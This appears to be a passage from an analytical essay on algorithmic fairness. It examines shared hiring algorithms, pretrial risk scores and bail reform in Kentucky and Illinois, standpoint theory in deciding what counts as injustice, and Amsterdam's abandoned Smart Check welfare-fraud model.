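Hedden and Raghavan accept that a particular social group's risk of being shut out of work depends on which algorithms are available. If every algorithm puts some group at the very bottom, employers who all use the same one are guaranteed to exclude a whole group, while using several may prevent this. A shared algorithm can't exclude a whole group if none of the algorithms is that biased, but a mixture of them still might. They don't think any of these assumptions is obviously the most realistic.

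Creel has since argued that what matters is whether a human considers the application, because someone whom the software screens out never had a chance. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a sports team that misses the playoffs still had a chance to win the championship when the season began. They grant that an interview can be good practice, but think that who gets the job matters much more. That view is fair for a single job, but less so for someone like Behm, who might have explained himself to a human if any firm had interviewed him.

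Critics might have a better case if a shared algorithm rejects the same people year after year. Hedden and Raghavan answer that any decent algorithm responds to new qualifications and recent performance, and that separate algorithms can also repeatedly reject the same person. If Firm 1 ranks the candidates A, B, C and Firm 2 ranks them C, B, A, the firms hire A and C. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, B is still jobless. With a shared ranking, a complete reversal would move the lowest-ranked candidate to the top.

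However, a jobless person can't show recent performance. In an example from Jain and colleagues, if every company's software rejects people with gaps in their employment, someone who stopped work to care for a child may never get back into work, and each rejection makes the gap longer. Sharing one algorithm could cause this, but so could a hundred different algorithms that all penalize gaps. Employers did much the same without shared software when they advertised only to people who already had jobs. The shared criterion seems to be the more serious problem, and competition among software companies might not fix it.

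Having many paths can also favor people with the means to try them all. Hedden and Raghavan imagine that half of all colleges accept only the SAT and half only the ACT, another admissions test. A student who can afford to prepare for both can apply everywhere, while others have to choose one test. If every college accepted either test, that advantage would disappear.

### The objections they accept

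Hedden and Raghavan think that a shared algorithm can waste information. Firms that judge candidates independently make different mistakes, so a good candidate whom one firm underrates may impress another. Hedden and Raghavan simulated a market with 1,000 candidates, in which firms' estimates of each candidate's quality included some random error. Firms hired better people on average when each made its own estimate than when they all used a single estimate of similar accuracy.

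An earlier model by Raghavan and the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg shows that competition won't always prevent this. Each firm can have good reason to switch to a more accurate shared algorithm even though the firms would hire better people overall if none of them did.

The best system in the simulation was a shared algorithm that averaged all the firms' separate estimates. But someone would have to collect those estimates, and if they came from hundreds of hiring managers, that could defeat the purpose of using an algorithm. Real firms also tend to make similar mistakes, such as overrating attractive applicants, so using separate judgments would help less than it did in the simulation.

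The objection Hedden and Raghavan find perhaps most compelling is that a shared algorithm may never discover some good candidates. If the first few recruiters scroll past somebody's profile, a hiring platform may treat this as a sign of low quality and stop showing it. Hedden and Raghavan simulated 100 candidates over 200 rounds of hiring, with firms always choosing whoever looked best at the time. Firms that started with separate information hired better people than firms that started with the same information, and their choices revealed more about which candidates were good. A shared algorithm that started with all the firms' pooled information hired even better people.

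This objection also bears on inequality between groups. Hedden and Raghavan cite research using a Fortune 500 company's hiring data. In that research, an algorithm that gave extra credit to candidates with uncertain estimates selected a more diverse group than algorithms that picked the candidates with the highest estimates. The company had less information about minority candidates, so they received the extra credit more often. Employers have little reason to adopt such an algorithm voluntarily, because the hiring firm bears the risk and its competitors may benefit from what it learns. Jain and colleagues suggest using some randomness in hiring, which could have a similar effect.

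Evidence from real job markets would help show how much this matters in practice. Jain and colleagues want the EEOC to find out which applicants get rejected everywhere, because no single firm can see its competitors' decisions. The commission seems unlikely to do so soon, since it has proposed to stop collecting even basic figures on employers' workforces.

Hedden and Raghavan's defense also depends on the number of places being roughly fixed. They think it extends to college admissions and, more loosely, to lending. It seems weaker for loans, because a bank can respond to low scores by lending less. They leave medicine and criminal justice to future work. Courts don't have a fixed number of people to detain, so if every judge in a state uses the same risk score and it is too high for some kinds of defendant, the judges may detain more people.

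## Reforming pretrial detention instead of its risk scores

The number of defendants a court has to hold before trial is not fixed. A legislature can narrow the charges that allow detention, and judges can release more people, without changing any risk scores. This makes pretrial detention a good test of what follows from judging the structure around a decision illegitimate, and Green examines it in detail.

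In most American states, a judge can release a newly arrested defendant, demand money as a guarantee that they will return (cash bail), or order them held. Many courts give the judge a risk score. Green answers yes to both questions about social hierarchy here, because oppression helped create the risk that people are jailed for, and jailing them takes away their freedom and often their work. Green proposes that reformers change what happens before and after the decision.

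### Before the decision and after it

The relational response is to reduce the disparity that reaches the judge. Green takes it from Anderson and from the legal scholar Martha Minow, who described a "dilemma of difference" in which treating everyone the same can preserve the effects of past disadvantage, but special treatment can stigmatize the people who receive it. A court faces this dilemma when it chooses between one cut-off for all defendants and a higher one for Black defendants. If the groups reoffended at the same rate, the court wouldn't have to choose. Green therefore recommends repealing offenses that governments created to control minorities, and improving access to education, welfare and affordable housing, citing research that all three reduce crime.

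The structural response, which Green takes from Fishkin, is to reduce the harm to people whom the decision goes against. A state can detain fewer people at every level of risk. It can offer high-risk defendants treatment or housing instead of jail. It can also limit the damage from detention, for instance by protecting the jobs of people jailed while awaiting trial.

Green's third step is to ask whether an algorithm would help with any of this, and Green accepts that it may not. Several states use software to clear old criminal records, which probably helps poor and minority residents most. San Francisco used data to keep mothers and babies in a nutrition program. Statistical analysis also helped campaigners show how police stop-and-frisk tactics burdened minorities. A court could even keep its risk score and use it to decide who gets help.

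Green also wants risk scores to account for what detention does to defendants and their communities. Corbett-Davies and Goel's reasoning about thresholds already allows for this. Counting lost jobs and broken leases might raise the estimated harm of detention by half, which would raise the threshold in their example from 50 to 75 percent. Someone who accepts only the formal approach could support that change, because it changes only the decision rule.

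### Half as many people in jail

The earlier example of two groups of 100 defendants, with base rates of 50 and 20 percent, shows how the structural response affects the conflict between fairness tests. The court used to detain everyone the tool flagged, 50 people in group 1 and 20 in group 2. Suppose the legislature then forbids detention for minor charges, which frees half of the flagged people in each group. For simplicity, suppose also that the people still in jail are as likely to reoffend as the flagged people were before.

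| | Group 1 before | Group 1 after | Group 2 before | Group 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detained, would reoffend | 30 | 15 | 12 | 6 |
| Detained, would not reoffend | 20 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Share of detainees who would reoffend | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Share of harmless people detained | 40% | 20% | 10% | 5% |

A harmless person in group 1 is still four times as likely to be in jail as a harmless person in group 2. Chouldechova's identity applies as before, because the base rates still differ. But the court now jails 14 harmless people instead of 28, and the gap between the groups in the share of harmless people jailed has shrunk from 30 percentage points to 15. The drawback is that 21 people who will reoffend are now free, 15 of them from group 1.

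The relational response would reduce the conflict by changing the base rates. Suppose better housing and schools lower group 1's base rate from 50 to 35 percent, while the tool's positive predictive value stays at 60 percent and its false negative rate at 40 percent. Of every 100 people in group 1, the tool then flags 21 of the 35 who will reoffend and 14 of the 65 who will not. The false positive rate falls from 40 to about 22 percent, compared with 10 percent in group 2. If group 1's base rate fell to 20 percent, the conflict would disappear because its false positive rate would also be 10 percent.

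Green says that these reforms allow an "escape" from the impossibility of fairness. Equal base rates were always one of the theorem's two exceptions, and the relational response moves society toward that exception. The structural response makes less depend on the theorem, which still holds. Green concedes that nobody can satisfy all the definitions of fairness when deciding about individuals in an unequal society. Reformers escape only the belief that this limits reform in general. Correcting that belief is useful, but 35 of the 70 flagged people who used to go to jail still do, and the choice between error rates is as hard as before in their cases.

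### What detention does to defendants

The case for detaining fewer people depends on how much harm detention does and how much crime it prevents. Comparing detained defendants with released ones would be misleading, because judges detain people they think are dangerous. In *The Effects of Pre-Trial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment*, Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2016) avoid this problem by studying Philadelphia and Miami, where cases are assigned to bail judges more or less at random. Some judges are much stricter than others, so similar defendants may be detained or released depending on which judge they get. Court and tax records show what happens to them afterwards.

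In the 2018 published version, release within three days of the bail hearing lowered the chance of conviction by about 14 percentage points, mainly because fewer people pleaded guilty. Dobbie and colleagues think jail weakens a defendant's bargaining position, presumably because pleading guilty can be the quickest way to get out. Release also raised the chance of having a formal job three to four years later by about 9 percentage points. They attribute this partly to released defendants avoiding convictions that would have hurt their job prospects.

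Release also raised the chance of missing a court date by about 16 percentage points and the chance of a new arrest before the case ended by about 19 points. After the case ended, however, released defendants were about 12 points less likely to be arrested again. The researchers detected no net effect on crime.

Green cites this result to argue that detention improves safety less than its defenders suppose. That seems right over several years. But the person robbed this month by a released defendant is unlikely to be the person who avoids a robbery two years from now, and a government may reasonably care more about the first person if the later benefit is uncertain. As Dobbie and Yang (2021) note, the estimates also apply only to "marginal" defendants, whom a strict judge would hold and a lenient one would release. The estimates are good evidence for releasing somewhat more people, but they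 are weak evidence about defendants whom every judge would detain, and halving the number of people in jail could mean releasing some of those defendants.

### Better scores in Kentucky

Kentucky tried to give judges better information while keeping the structure of pretrial detention. A 2011 law required them to consider a risk score in bail decisions. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), the legal scholar Megan Stevenson studied more than a million cases and found that judges changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly. The changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crime by released defendants also increased. After accounting for differences in regional trends, she found that the scores had no effect on racial disparities in detention.

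In July 2013 all 120 Kentucky counties switched to a newer score, the Public Safety Assessment. A year later, the Arnold Foundation's *Results from the First Six Months of the Public Safety Assessment* (2014) reported that crime by defendants on release had fallen by close to 15 percent while judges released more people, which the foundation called a "truly remarkable result". Stevenson's study found no such fall in crime.

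Bad predictions probably don't explain the disappointment. In *Public safety assessment* (2020), DeMichele and colleagues used 164,597 Kentucky records and found that the newer score predicted about as well as the field generally expects. The score predicted missed court dates somewhat differently by race, though the researchers did not think this led to disparate impact. Stevenson and Doleac (2018), who also looked at Virginia, conclude that the effects of such tools depend crucially on how judges use them.

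Green uses Kentucky as evidence against relying on scores, and recommends experiments on how people respond to an algorithm's advice before a court adopts the algorithm. The Kentucky results also suggest a problem for Green's own program, because judges who can disregard a score may also find ways around a structural reform.

### Illinois without cash bail

In September 2023 Illinois became the first state to abolish cash bail entirely. Under its Pretrial Fairness Act, prosecutors who want to keep a defendant in jail must file a petition, which they can do only for certain charges. They must show by clear and convincing evidence that the defendant is dangerous or likely to flee, and that no milder condition would be enough. The law is close to Green's structural response because it limits detention regardless of the defendant's risk score.

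Some benefits are clear. Illinois had been collecting more than $140 million a year in bail money, according to the Coalition to End Money Bond's *It's Been Three Years Since the Pretrial Fairness Act Went Into Effect* (2026). WGLT's *Statewide data shows McLean County detains defendants awaiting trial at higher rates* (2026) reports that only about a third of defendants in small rural counties used to have a lawyer when a judge set bail, and that all of them now have one.

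The effect on jails is less clear. Researchers at Loyola University Chicago found that in the law's first year, average jail populations fell by 14 percent in both Cook County, which includes Chicago, and other urban counties, and by 25 percent in rural ones. Olson, Stemen and colleagues (2025) found in *Pretrial Detention and Supervision Under the PFA* that by July 2025 the statewide total was still lower than before the law, but Cook, Lake and Kane counties held more people awaiting trial than they had under cash bail.

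Local officials' decisions explain part of this. Prosecutors in one county sought detention in 15 percent of the cases where the law allowed it, while those in another sought it in 95 percent (Griffin 2024, *Front & Center #7*). Cook County elected a new chief prosecutor who asked for detention more often, and its sheriff was phasing out electronic monitoring. *What's Driving Increases in the Cook County Jail Population*, from the Loyola University Chicago Center for Criminal Justice, reports that quarterly admissions to the county's jail rose by 40 percent between late 2023 and mid-2025.

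The law may also have left courts another way to detain people. A court needs strong evidence to detain someone at first but much less to jail them for breaking the conditions of release. Missing a hearing can mean up to 30 days in jail. Olson and colleagues point out that a judge may be able to revoke release even when neither the original charge nor the violation would have justified detention at the start. Practitioners told them that such cases were helping to push jail populations back up, and the researchers were still checking this against court data.

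Meanwhile, the number of people in jail or under supervision before trial rose by 17 percent, or about 6,500 people. The number under supervision in rural counties grew by 138 percent. Most of that growth probably comes from a new state agency that offers supervision where none existed, not from the end of cash bail. Supervision is much better than jail, so a reformer could count this as progress. But anyone who measured the reform only by its effect on jails would miss that the state now jails or supervises more people who haven't been convicted.

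Volunteers who watched 167 detention hearings in Chicago in spring 2025 saw a problem similar to Kentucky's. Judges granted 74 percent of prosecutors' petitions. About 30 percent of defendants had low risk scores that pointed toward release with limited conditions, but judges jailed or electronically monitored 41 of these 51 people (80 percent), the Illinois Network for Pretrial Justice (2026) reports. The network supports the law, and its volunteers saw only cases in which prosecutors wanted detention, so the low scorers may have faced unusually serious charges. Even so, the scores seem to have had little influence on the judges' decisions.

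In those hearings, 96 percent of the people prosecutors sought to jail were Black or Latino. We can't tell from that figure alone whether prosecutors treated similar defendants alike, because we would also need to know who was arrested and for what. But the reform hasn't removed the disparity that worries Green. O'Connor (2026), in *Illinois ended cash bail. Who gets held before trial in 2026?*, also found that racial and economic disparities persist in Cook County, particularly among people charged with possessing guns.

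### Crime and missed court dates

Crime in Illinois fell after the law took effect, but it also fell across the country. Supporters cite the Illinois decline as proof that the law is safe, while Griffin notes that crime there might have fallen further under the old system. Olson told a county council in April 2026 that missed court dates had not changed significantly.

Both sides choose their figures carefully. The coalition says that 94 percent of the more than 177,000 people released before trial in Cook County have not been charged with a new offense against a person. The other 6 percent is more than 10,000 people, and the figure leaves out theft and other property crime and offers no comparison with cash bail. *Three things to know three years later* (Tabor and Kapoor, 2026), written for the free-market group Illinois Policy, reports that after cash bail ended, more defendants went free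 and more faced new charges while free than among similar Cook County defendants before. More releases would be expected to produce more charges, so the important question is how large the increase was.

An earlier reform in Cook County suggests why the two sides can both be partly right. After a 2017 court order discouraged unaffordable bail, the share of felony defendants released before trial rose from 77 to 81 percent. The share of released defendants accused of new crimes stayed at about 17 percent, according to the Circuit Court of Cook County's *Loyola study confirms that bail reforms increase equal justice*. The increase amounts to 40 more releases per 1,000 defendants. If each release raised the chance of a new arrest by 19 points, as in Philadelphia and Miami, those releases would lead to about eight more arrests. That would barely change the rate among released defendants and would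 not be visible in a city's crime statistics, but it would still mean some additional victims.

By the same comparison, the reform looks worse on court appearances. Missed court dates rose from 17 to 20 percent, a larger increase than 40 additional releases would produce at the Philadelphia and Miami rate. Perhaps some defendants had been returning to court to get their bail money back. Text-message reminders might bring some of them back, and courts can send them without predicting who will fail to appear.

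Better data would help settle these arguments. The Pretrial Fairness Act requires two state bodies to collect and publish figures on jail populations, rearrests and court appearances. The coalition says the two bodies have not done so, and two organizations have sued to make them comply.

### Washington's objection

On August 25, 2025, President Trump issued an executive order against "cashless bail". It told officials to review, and possibly end, federal funding for states that had eliminated cash bail for crimes that "pose a clear threat to public safety" (Griffin, 2025, *Front & Center Newsletter #11*). An accompanying press release blamed bail reform for a "government-backed crime spree".

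The Illinois results don't support that description. Olson told CNN that the jail population had fallen a little, hearings had become longer, and crime did not seem to have risen. CUNY ISLG's *Tracking Real-Life Cases, Data Shows Reforms Reduced Jail Populations without Spiking Crime* also finds, in data from several cities and counties, that most people released before trial were not booked into jail again, and that there was no apparent link between jailing fewer people and a rise in violent crime. A correlation across cities can't rule out a small effect, but a large increase in crime would probably show up in the data.

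Cash bail is also an odd way to protect the public, because a dangerous defendant with money can pay and leave. Tabor and Kapoor agree with the law's supporters about this, though they want Illinois to allow detention in more cases. By their count, almost half of the people arrested in Cook County are ineligible for detention after their first court appearance. They would change the rules for repeat offenders and for threats to property or animals.

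### Victims in the same neighborhoods

In the two-group example, group 1 gains most from halving detention, since ten of the 14 harmless people spared jail belong to it. It may also lose most, because it includes 15 of the 21 additional people who will reoffend. If offenders mostly hurt people near them, the disadvantaged community that Green wants to protect includes both the harmless people spared jail and the people harmed by reoffending, and its members may disagree about whether halving detention is worth it.

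Jamal Simington, the police chief of Bloomington, Illinois, told the county council that his department often hears from victims who are traumatized again when they see the accused back in the community. He asked whether Loyola was measuring this. Olson answered that ethical limits on research make this difficult to measure statewide. So the evaluations measure jail days and court dates much better than victims' fear, which tends to make the reform look better than it is.

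Green replies that governments can answer risk with support instead of jail, "without compromising public safety". Green cites programs that improved defendants' lives and lowered their risk, and places that stopped detaining people for misdemeanors and nonviolent felonies without an increase in reoffending. This is good evidence for the defendants covered by those programs and policies, but much weaker evidence for someone accused of beating a partner who is trying to leave. Job training may make him less violent by next year, but she needs protection immediately. Illinois at least allows prosecutors to seek detention in serious cases like this, so a structural reform can still include protection for her.

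### While the reforms are on their way

Reforms to housing and schools take years to change a base rate, and some reforms change little even after they pass. Whiting (2026) reports in *9 years after bail reform, pretrial detention rates remain the same* that Connecticut's rates are the same nine years after its legislature passed a bail reform. Meanwhile, judges there have had to decide cases every day.

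Green expects critics to call these reforms utopian. Drawing on the sociologist Erik Olin Wright, Green argues that reformers should first list desirable changes, then keep those that would probably work, and then look for the ones that could win enough support. Few will have enough support at any given time, so Green offers a set of options instead of a single plan. The relational and structural responses can each do good without the other, and small reforms can add up if they push in the same direction.

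This is sensible advice for a campaigner choosing what to work on, but it is less useful to a judge who must decide a defendant's case now. Green criticizes the idea that society must choose between a flawed algorithm and a flawed human, and rightly says other reforms are possible. Until one is adopted, though, the judge does face roughly that choice, and Green doesn't say which to prefer. The formal tests help here, as does evidence like Stevenson's about what judges do with scores. Green worries that scores can make preventive detention look scientific and so weaken the case for alternatives. That is possible, but using a better score now need not prevent a legislature from restricting detention later. Illinois abolished cash bail while its courts were using risk scores.

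The claim that each reform does good by itself also needs checking case by case. A state that released more people but supervised them so strictly that many returned to jail for missed appointments might help very few. Illinois may have done better than that, but we would need the unpublished data to know. Most of the disagreement about bail is now over Wright's second test, whether a reform would work, and Green's two responses don't settle it.

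A skeptic would object, more basically, that Green's method starts from its conclusion. Applying the first step to bail, Green says that the racial gap in reoffending reflects racial hierarchy because it can't be due to chance, inherent differences between groups, or bad measurement alone. Sowell would rule out the same explanations but reject the inference, since he thinks groups can differ for many reasons that are neither innate nor caused by oppression. Loury might accept that oppression began the pattern but doubt that oppression still sustains it. Green cites research on disadvantage and crime, but the method has no rule for how strong such evidence must be.

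The complaint weakens the relational response more than the structural one, because a plan to equalize base rates depends on knowing what causes the gap. The finding that jail pushes people into guilty pleas and out of work is a reason to use jail less, whatever defendants' race or the cause of their risk. Yet someone who answers no to both of Green's opening questions would go straight to the formal tests and might never consider detaining fewer people. Tabor and Kapoor argue, without any claim about social hierarchy, that bail punishes defendants for unproven crimes when they can't pay it.

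## Who decides when people disagree about injustice

Green's method can't start until someone has answered its two questions about social hierarchy. Sowell and MacKinnon would answer them differently, and careful people on both sides will probably go on disagreeing. A city choosing whether to use an algorithm therefore needs a person or body with the authority to decide. If a body has that authority, even people who think its decision is wrong have a reason to follow it, at least until they can get it changed.

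### Four candidates

In *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), Young proposed that oppressed groups should have a veto over policies that directly affect them, such as reproductive policy for women. Applied to algorithms, this would let the people at the bottom of a suspected hierarchy decide whether it exists. On this view, others should accept their decision because those people are harmed by a wrong answer and have rarely had a say. The main problem is that somebody has to pick the group first. The score that kept Mary Louis out of an apartment affected Black tenants, voucher-holders and everyone with bad credit, and choosing among them requires a view about which hierarchy matters. A landlord who denies that any hierarchy exists also has no reason to accept the verdict of a group that was chosen by assuming one does.

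Experts have a better claim to decide questions of cause. Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an authority is normally legitimate if people would act more in line with the reasons they already have by following its directions than by using their own judgement. A legislator who wants to know whether redlining lowered home ownership would probably do better to trust economic historians. But historians have no special skill in deciding whether a family's inherited advantages are unjust, which is a large part of the question. David Estlund makes a broader objection in *Democratic Authority* (2008), where he asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He means that knowing more than other people doesn't by itself give anyone the right to command them.

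Elected bodies can answer Estlund's question with Waldron's defense of majority voting. He defends it because it gives everyone's opinion the same weight, so the losers can't complain that anyone else's counted for more. But a small, disliked group can lose every vote, including votes about how others treat it. Waldron limits his argument to societies where most people take minority rights seriously, and a diagnosis of hierarchy is partly a judgment about whether a society does so. Elections also exclude some of the people concerned, since most American states don't let people vote while in prison for a felony.

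A court has to hear both sides, give reasons, and apply the same reasons to the next case. Rawls called the US Supreme Court an exemplar of public reason, meaning argument from principles that all citizens could reasonably be expected to accept. On this view, the losing side should comply because the court has justified the result by principles that side shares. But the shared principles are very general. The justices who decided the Harvard admissions case all accepted equal protection of the laws, yet they split over what it required.

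Having experts report on causes and voters or judges decide what is unjust seems sensible and would settle a good deal, but it may not fully separate the two tasks. If Kohler-Hausmann and Hu are right that choosing which differences to hold constant is partly a moral choice, the experts' report will already contain some of the judgement meant for voters or judges.

### Whether disadvantaged people see hierarchy better

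Green asks that disadvantaged communities have a significant voice, but not a veto, in answering the two questions. Green's reason is that they are "generally better able to identify social hierarchies" than privileged groups, and better able to explain that those hierarchies could have been different. Green cites the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins and the philosopher Sandra Harding, two of the main figures in standpoint theory.

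According to standpoint theory, people's social positions affect what they can easily find out, and people in subordinate positions can have an advantage in understanding the society that subordinates them. The theory grew out of Marx's idea that workers can see through capitalism, while owners have little reason to. Collins described Black women who worked as servants in white homes as "outsiders within". These women saw how white families behaved in private, so they were less likely to believe that white people's power came from being better. Harding argued that research should start from the lives of marginalized people because this raises questions that researchers from dominant groups don't think to ask. She thought this would make research more objective by exposing assumptions that those researchers all share.

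The theory relies on differences in both evidence and motive. A landlord who turns down an applicant sees one refusal, while an applicant turned down by fifteen landlords knows about all fifteen. The applicant also has a strong reason to find out why, whereas the landlord might prefer not to know. But the applicant can't see how those landlords treated other people with the same credit record. Finding that out takes something like the audit experiments with fictitious applicants, which people of any background can run.

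In "Is There an Epistemic Advantage to Being Oppressed?" (2023), Lidal Dror accepts that oppressed people often know more about their oppression, because they have relevant experiences and good reasons to think about them. But he doubts that oppression gives them an advantage in principle, because other people can learn much of the same by listening, reading and caring about the answer, and some oppressed people never learn it. If so, a person's social position is only a rough guide to what they know.

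Defenders can accept most of this. The philosopher Alison Wylie denied in 2003 that standpoint theorists have to claim any automatic privilege for the oppressed, and Harding held that people achieve a standpoint through reflection and political struggle. Defenders can add that even a contingent advantage is a good reason to consult someone. That seems to be a good defense of Green, who says only "generally" and asks only for a voice. But it would be a poor argument for giving a community the last word on why its members have less schooling or more arrests, because growing up in a neighborhood doesn't show anyone what would have happened under a different housing policy.

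Some evidence suggests that outsiders misjudge what affected people think. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports that people who don't receive welfare benefits overestimate how far recipients trust AI in welfare decisions, even when researchers pay them for accurate guesses. This is a strong reason to ask recipients what they think, but knowing how they feel about an algorithm isn't enough to determine whether it treats them unjustly.

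### Who speaks for the group

The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò accepts the basic claims of standpoint theory but objects to how people use it. In "Being-in-the-Room Privilege" (2020), he describes meetings where people defer to attendees from marginalized groups. These attendees are seldom typical of their groups. The people most affected by injustice are more likely to be in prison, out of work or without internet access, so those at the meeting often defer to a professional with a university degree. Táíwò also writes that "oppression is not a prep school", because he doubts that suffering makes people wise.

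He would rather build institutions that get things done for the people outside the room. His example is Flint, Michigan, where officials insisted the tap water was safe. Residents knew it looked and smelled wrong, and they worked with scientists who could measure the lead. The residents' experience and the scientists' tests were both necessary.

A defender of Green could reply that unrepresentative advisers are better than none, and that a city can choose them more carefully, for instance by drawing them at random from everyone who receives a benefit. Random selection would deal with much of Táíwò's worry about elites, but the city would still have to decide what to do when the advisers disagree.

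### One finding of bias in Chicago

*Evidence of What, for Whom?* (Ziosi and Pruss, 2024) examines disagreement about what bias means. It draws on interviews with 18 people, mostly from the Chicago area, about policing and an algorithm that predicts where crime will happen. Researchers at the University of Chicago had published the algorithm in 2022, and no police department was using it. Its developers had also compared crime with arrests. When crime rose in richer neighborhoods, arrests rose too, but in poorer neighborhoods arrests fell without a matching fall in crime. The developers called this enforcement bias, suggested that the police, short of resources, put wealthy areas first, and recommended distributing patrols according to need.

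Seven of the people interviewed worked for community organizations, four of them at groups that help people returning from prison. Six were researchers, including one of the algorithm's developers. The other five came from the public sector: two police officers, a county commissioner, and two people from contractors or oversight bodies. Only eight of the 18 had direct experience or knowledge of the algorithm. The interviewees drew quite different lessons from the evidence of bias.

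| Who | What they thought lay behind the bias | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Three academic researchers, including the developer | Police in the wrong places | A better distribution of patrols |
| One police officer | Nothing unfair, since police go where the crime is | More police in high-crime areas, and the new software |
| The county commissioner | Unconscious prejudice | Training for police and judges |
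| Researchers who work with people harmed by the police | Records that hide police misconduct | Independent data on the police |
| Many of the community organizations | Segregation and racism | Investment in neighborhoods, and in some cases no predictive policing at all |

People in the same line of work also disagreed. The developer didn't want the police to use the tool directly to assign patrols. The other police officer thought such software could keep officers at their desks when their job was to be out among people. Some groups that work with former prisoners wanted the state to clear old criminal records, while other people wanted it to hold the police to account.

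Eighteen interviews can't establish how common any of these views is, especially since 62 people received invitations, but they do show that people can use the same measured bias to support opposite demands. If arrests don't keep up with crime in poor neighborhoods, someone could conclude that the police neglect those neighborhoods and should send more officers. Someone who thinks officers make those neighborhoods less safe could respond to the same figures by wanting the money spent on something else.

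One interviewee, discussing bias, asked "who's the judge?" Ziosi and Pruss answer with standpoint theory. They think responses to bias should center on communities affected by incarceration, and that this would leave no room for predictive policing. The interviews give their conclusion only partial support. Only two of the 18 interviewees had been through the criminal legal system, though seven more worked directly with people who had. A researcher and a police officer both said that many residents of high-crime neighborhoods want more police. A community worker agreed that many older Black residents do, but said "it's the only tool they know".

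That may well be true, but it also discounts what disadvantaged people say, which standpoint theory was meant to discourage. A standpoint theorist can reply that a standpoint comes from reflection, so an unconsidered opinion doesn't count as one. But then someone has to judge whose reflection has succeeded, and the residents who want more police might reasonably ask why that person should be someone who disagrees with them.

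### Amsterdam builds a fair model

Amsterdam shows how several of these candidates behave in practice, because it had a council of benefit recipients, expert advisers, an elected city council and a working algorithm. The fullest account is Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by three news organizations.

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application and can send it to investigators, who may ask for bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the initial screening. It hoped to investigate fewer people, find more applications with errors, save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. The city was also anxious to avoid another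 scandal. The national government, with the help of an algorithm, had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, and it resigned over this in 2021.

The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file, and left out gender, nationality and age. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public description of the model in the Algorithm Register, the model never decided an application. One employee would check each flag, another would investigate, and a third would decide whether to pay.

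The city tested the first version in 2022 on applications from the previous year. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the original model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
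| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows look worse for non-Dutch applicants and the last looks worse for Dutch applicants, because the base rates differed. The city chose to equalize the second row, the share of each group that the model wrongly flags. It reasoned that needless investigations do real harm and that this harm should fall equally on every group.

This is a humane reason, but equalizing this measure can still leave people who needed no investigation more likely to be flagged in one group than in the other. Based on the table, about 53 percent of Dutch applicants needed no investigation (13.7 divided by 25.9 percent), compared with about 40 percent of non-Dutch applicants. If the city had brought the second row to 15 percent for both groups, the model would still have flagged 28 percent of the Dutch applicants who needed no investigation and 37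 percent of the non-Dutch ones. Even these figures depend on investigators' opinions about who deserved investigation, which the city admitted were partly subjective.

By the city's measure, the model was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The team responded by reweighting the training data. It gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones among past cases that had deserved investigation, and did the reverse among cases that had not. This weakened the link the model had learned between errors and traits associated with a non-Western background.

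The correction almost eliminated the gap by nationality. But the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially, and the model became worse for full-time parents compared with everyone else. The city had not tried to correct for gender. Unusually, it had also tested its caseworkers and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

### The live pilot and the decision to stop

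In 2023 the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August, while the city's register lists April to July. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than other people. The model also led to more investigations instead of fewer and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications with problems.

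The excess of investigations probably came from a cut-off that was too low, which the city could have raised. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people. The reversal of the bias has been harder to explain. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted perhaps another 12 months to work on it, but in late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. It had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

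Twenty months earlier, the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body of benefit recipients and their advocates, had asked the city to stop. City employees first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021, and its comments led them to use fewer variables and to drop age. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the city should end the experiment because it affected citizens' fundamental rights. It called the algorithm "disproportionate" because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. Deloitte and the city's data protection officer had both approved the project. De Koning thought the council would never have agreed to the project because there was "too much emotion in that group".

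The city argued that Smart Check was proportionate because it looked for serious errors as well as fraud, and people who are overpaid by mistake may have to pay the money back later, when they can't afford to. Recipients could reply that the city might find those errors by helping people fill in the form. No bias test could have settled this disagreement, because it is about how a government should treat people who need money from it. Until 2007, Amsterdam's policy was to visit every applicant's home, which treated all groups identically but meant investigating every honest applicant.

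### Which complaint decided the matter

Groot Wassink said it would have been very difficult to justify continuing with an algorithm that "contained enormous bias", and that other parties would rightly have criticized that choice. So the city gave up Smart Check because of the statistical complaint, though the model's poor accuracy made this easier. When recipients had objected earlier, the city went ahead anyway once its own tests looked good. If the pilot had produced equal error rates and fewer investigations, Smart Check would probably have continued over the Participation Council's objections.

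The bias test also had little to do with social hierarchy. It treated an excess of wrongly flagged Dutch nationals as the same kind of problem as an excess of wrongly flagged migrants. Someone using Green's questions would probably worry about the result for women much more than the one for Dutch nationals. Groot Wassink never had to say which groups stood lower in Dutch society, because the model had failed by a standard that nearly everyone accepted.

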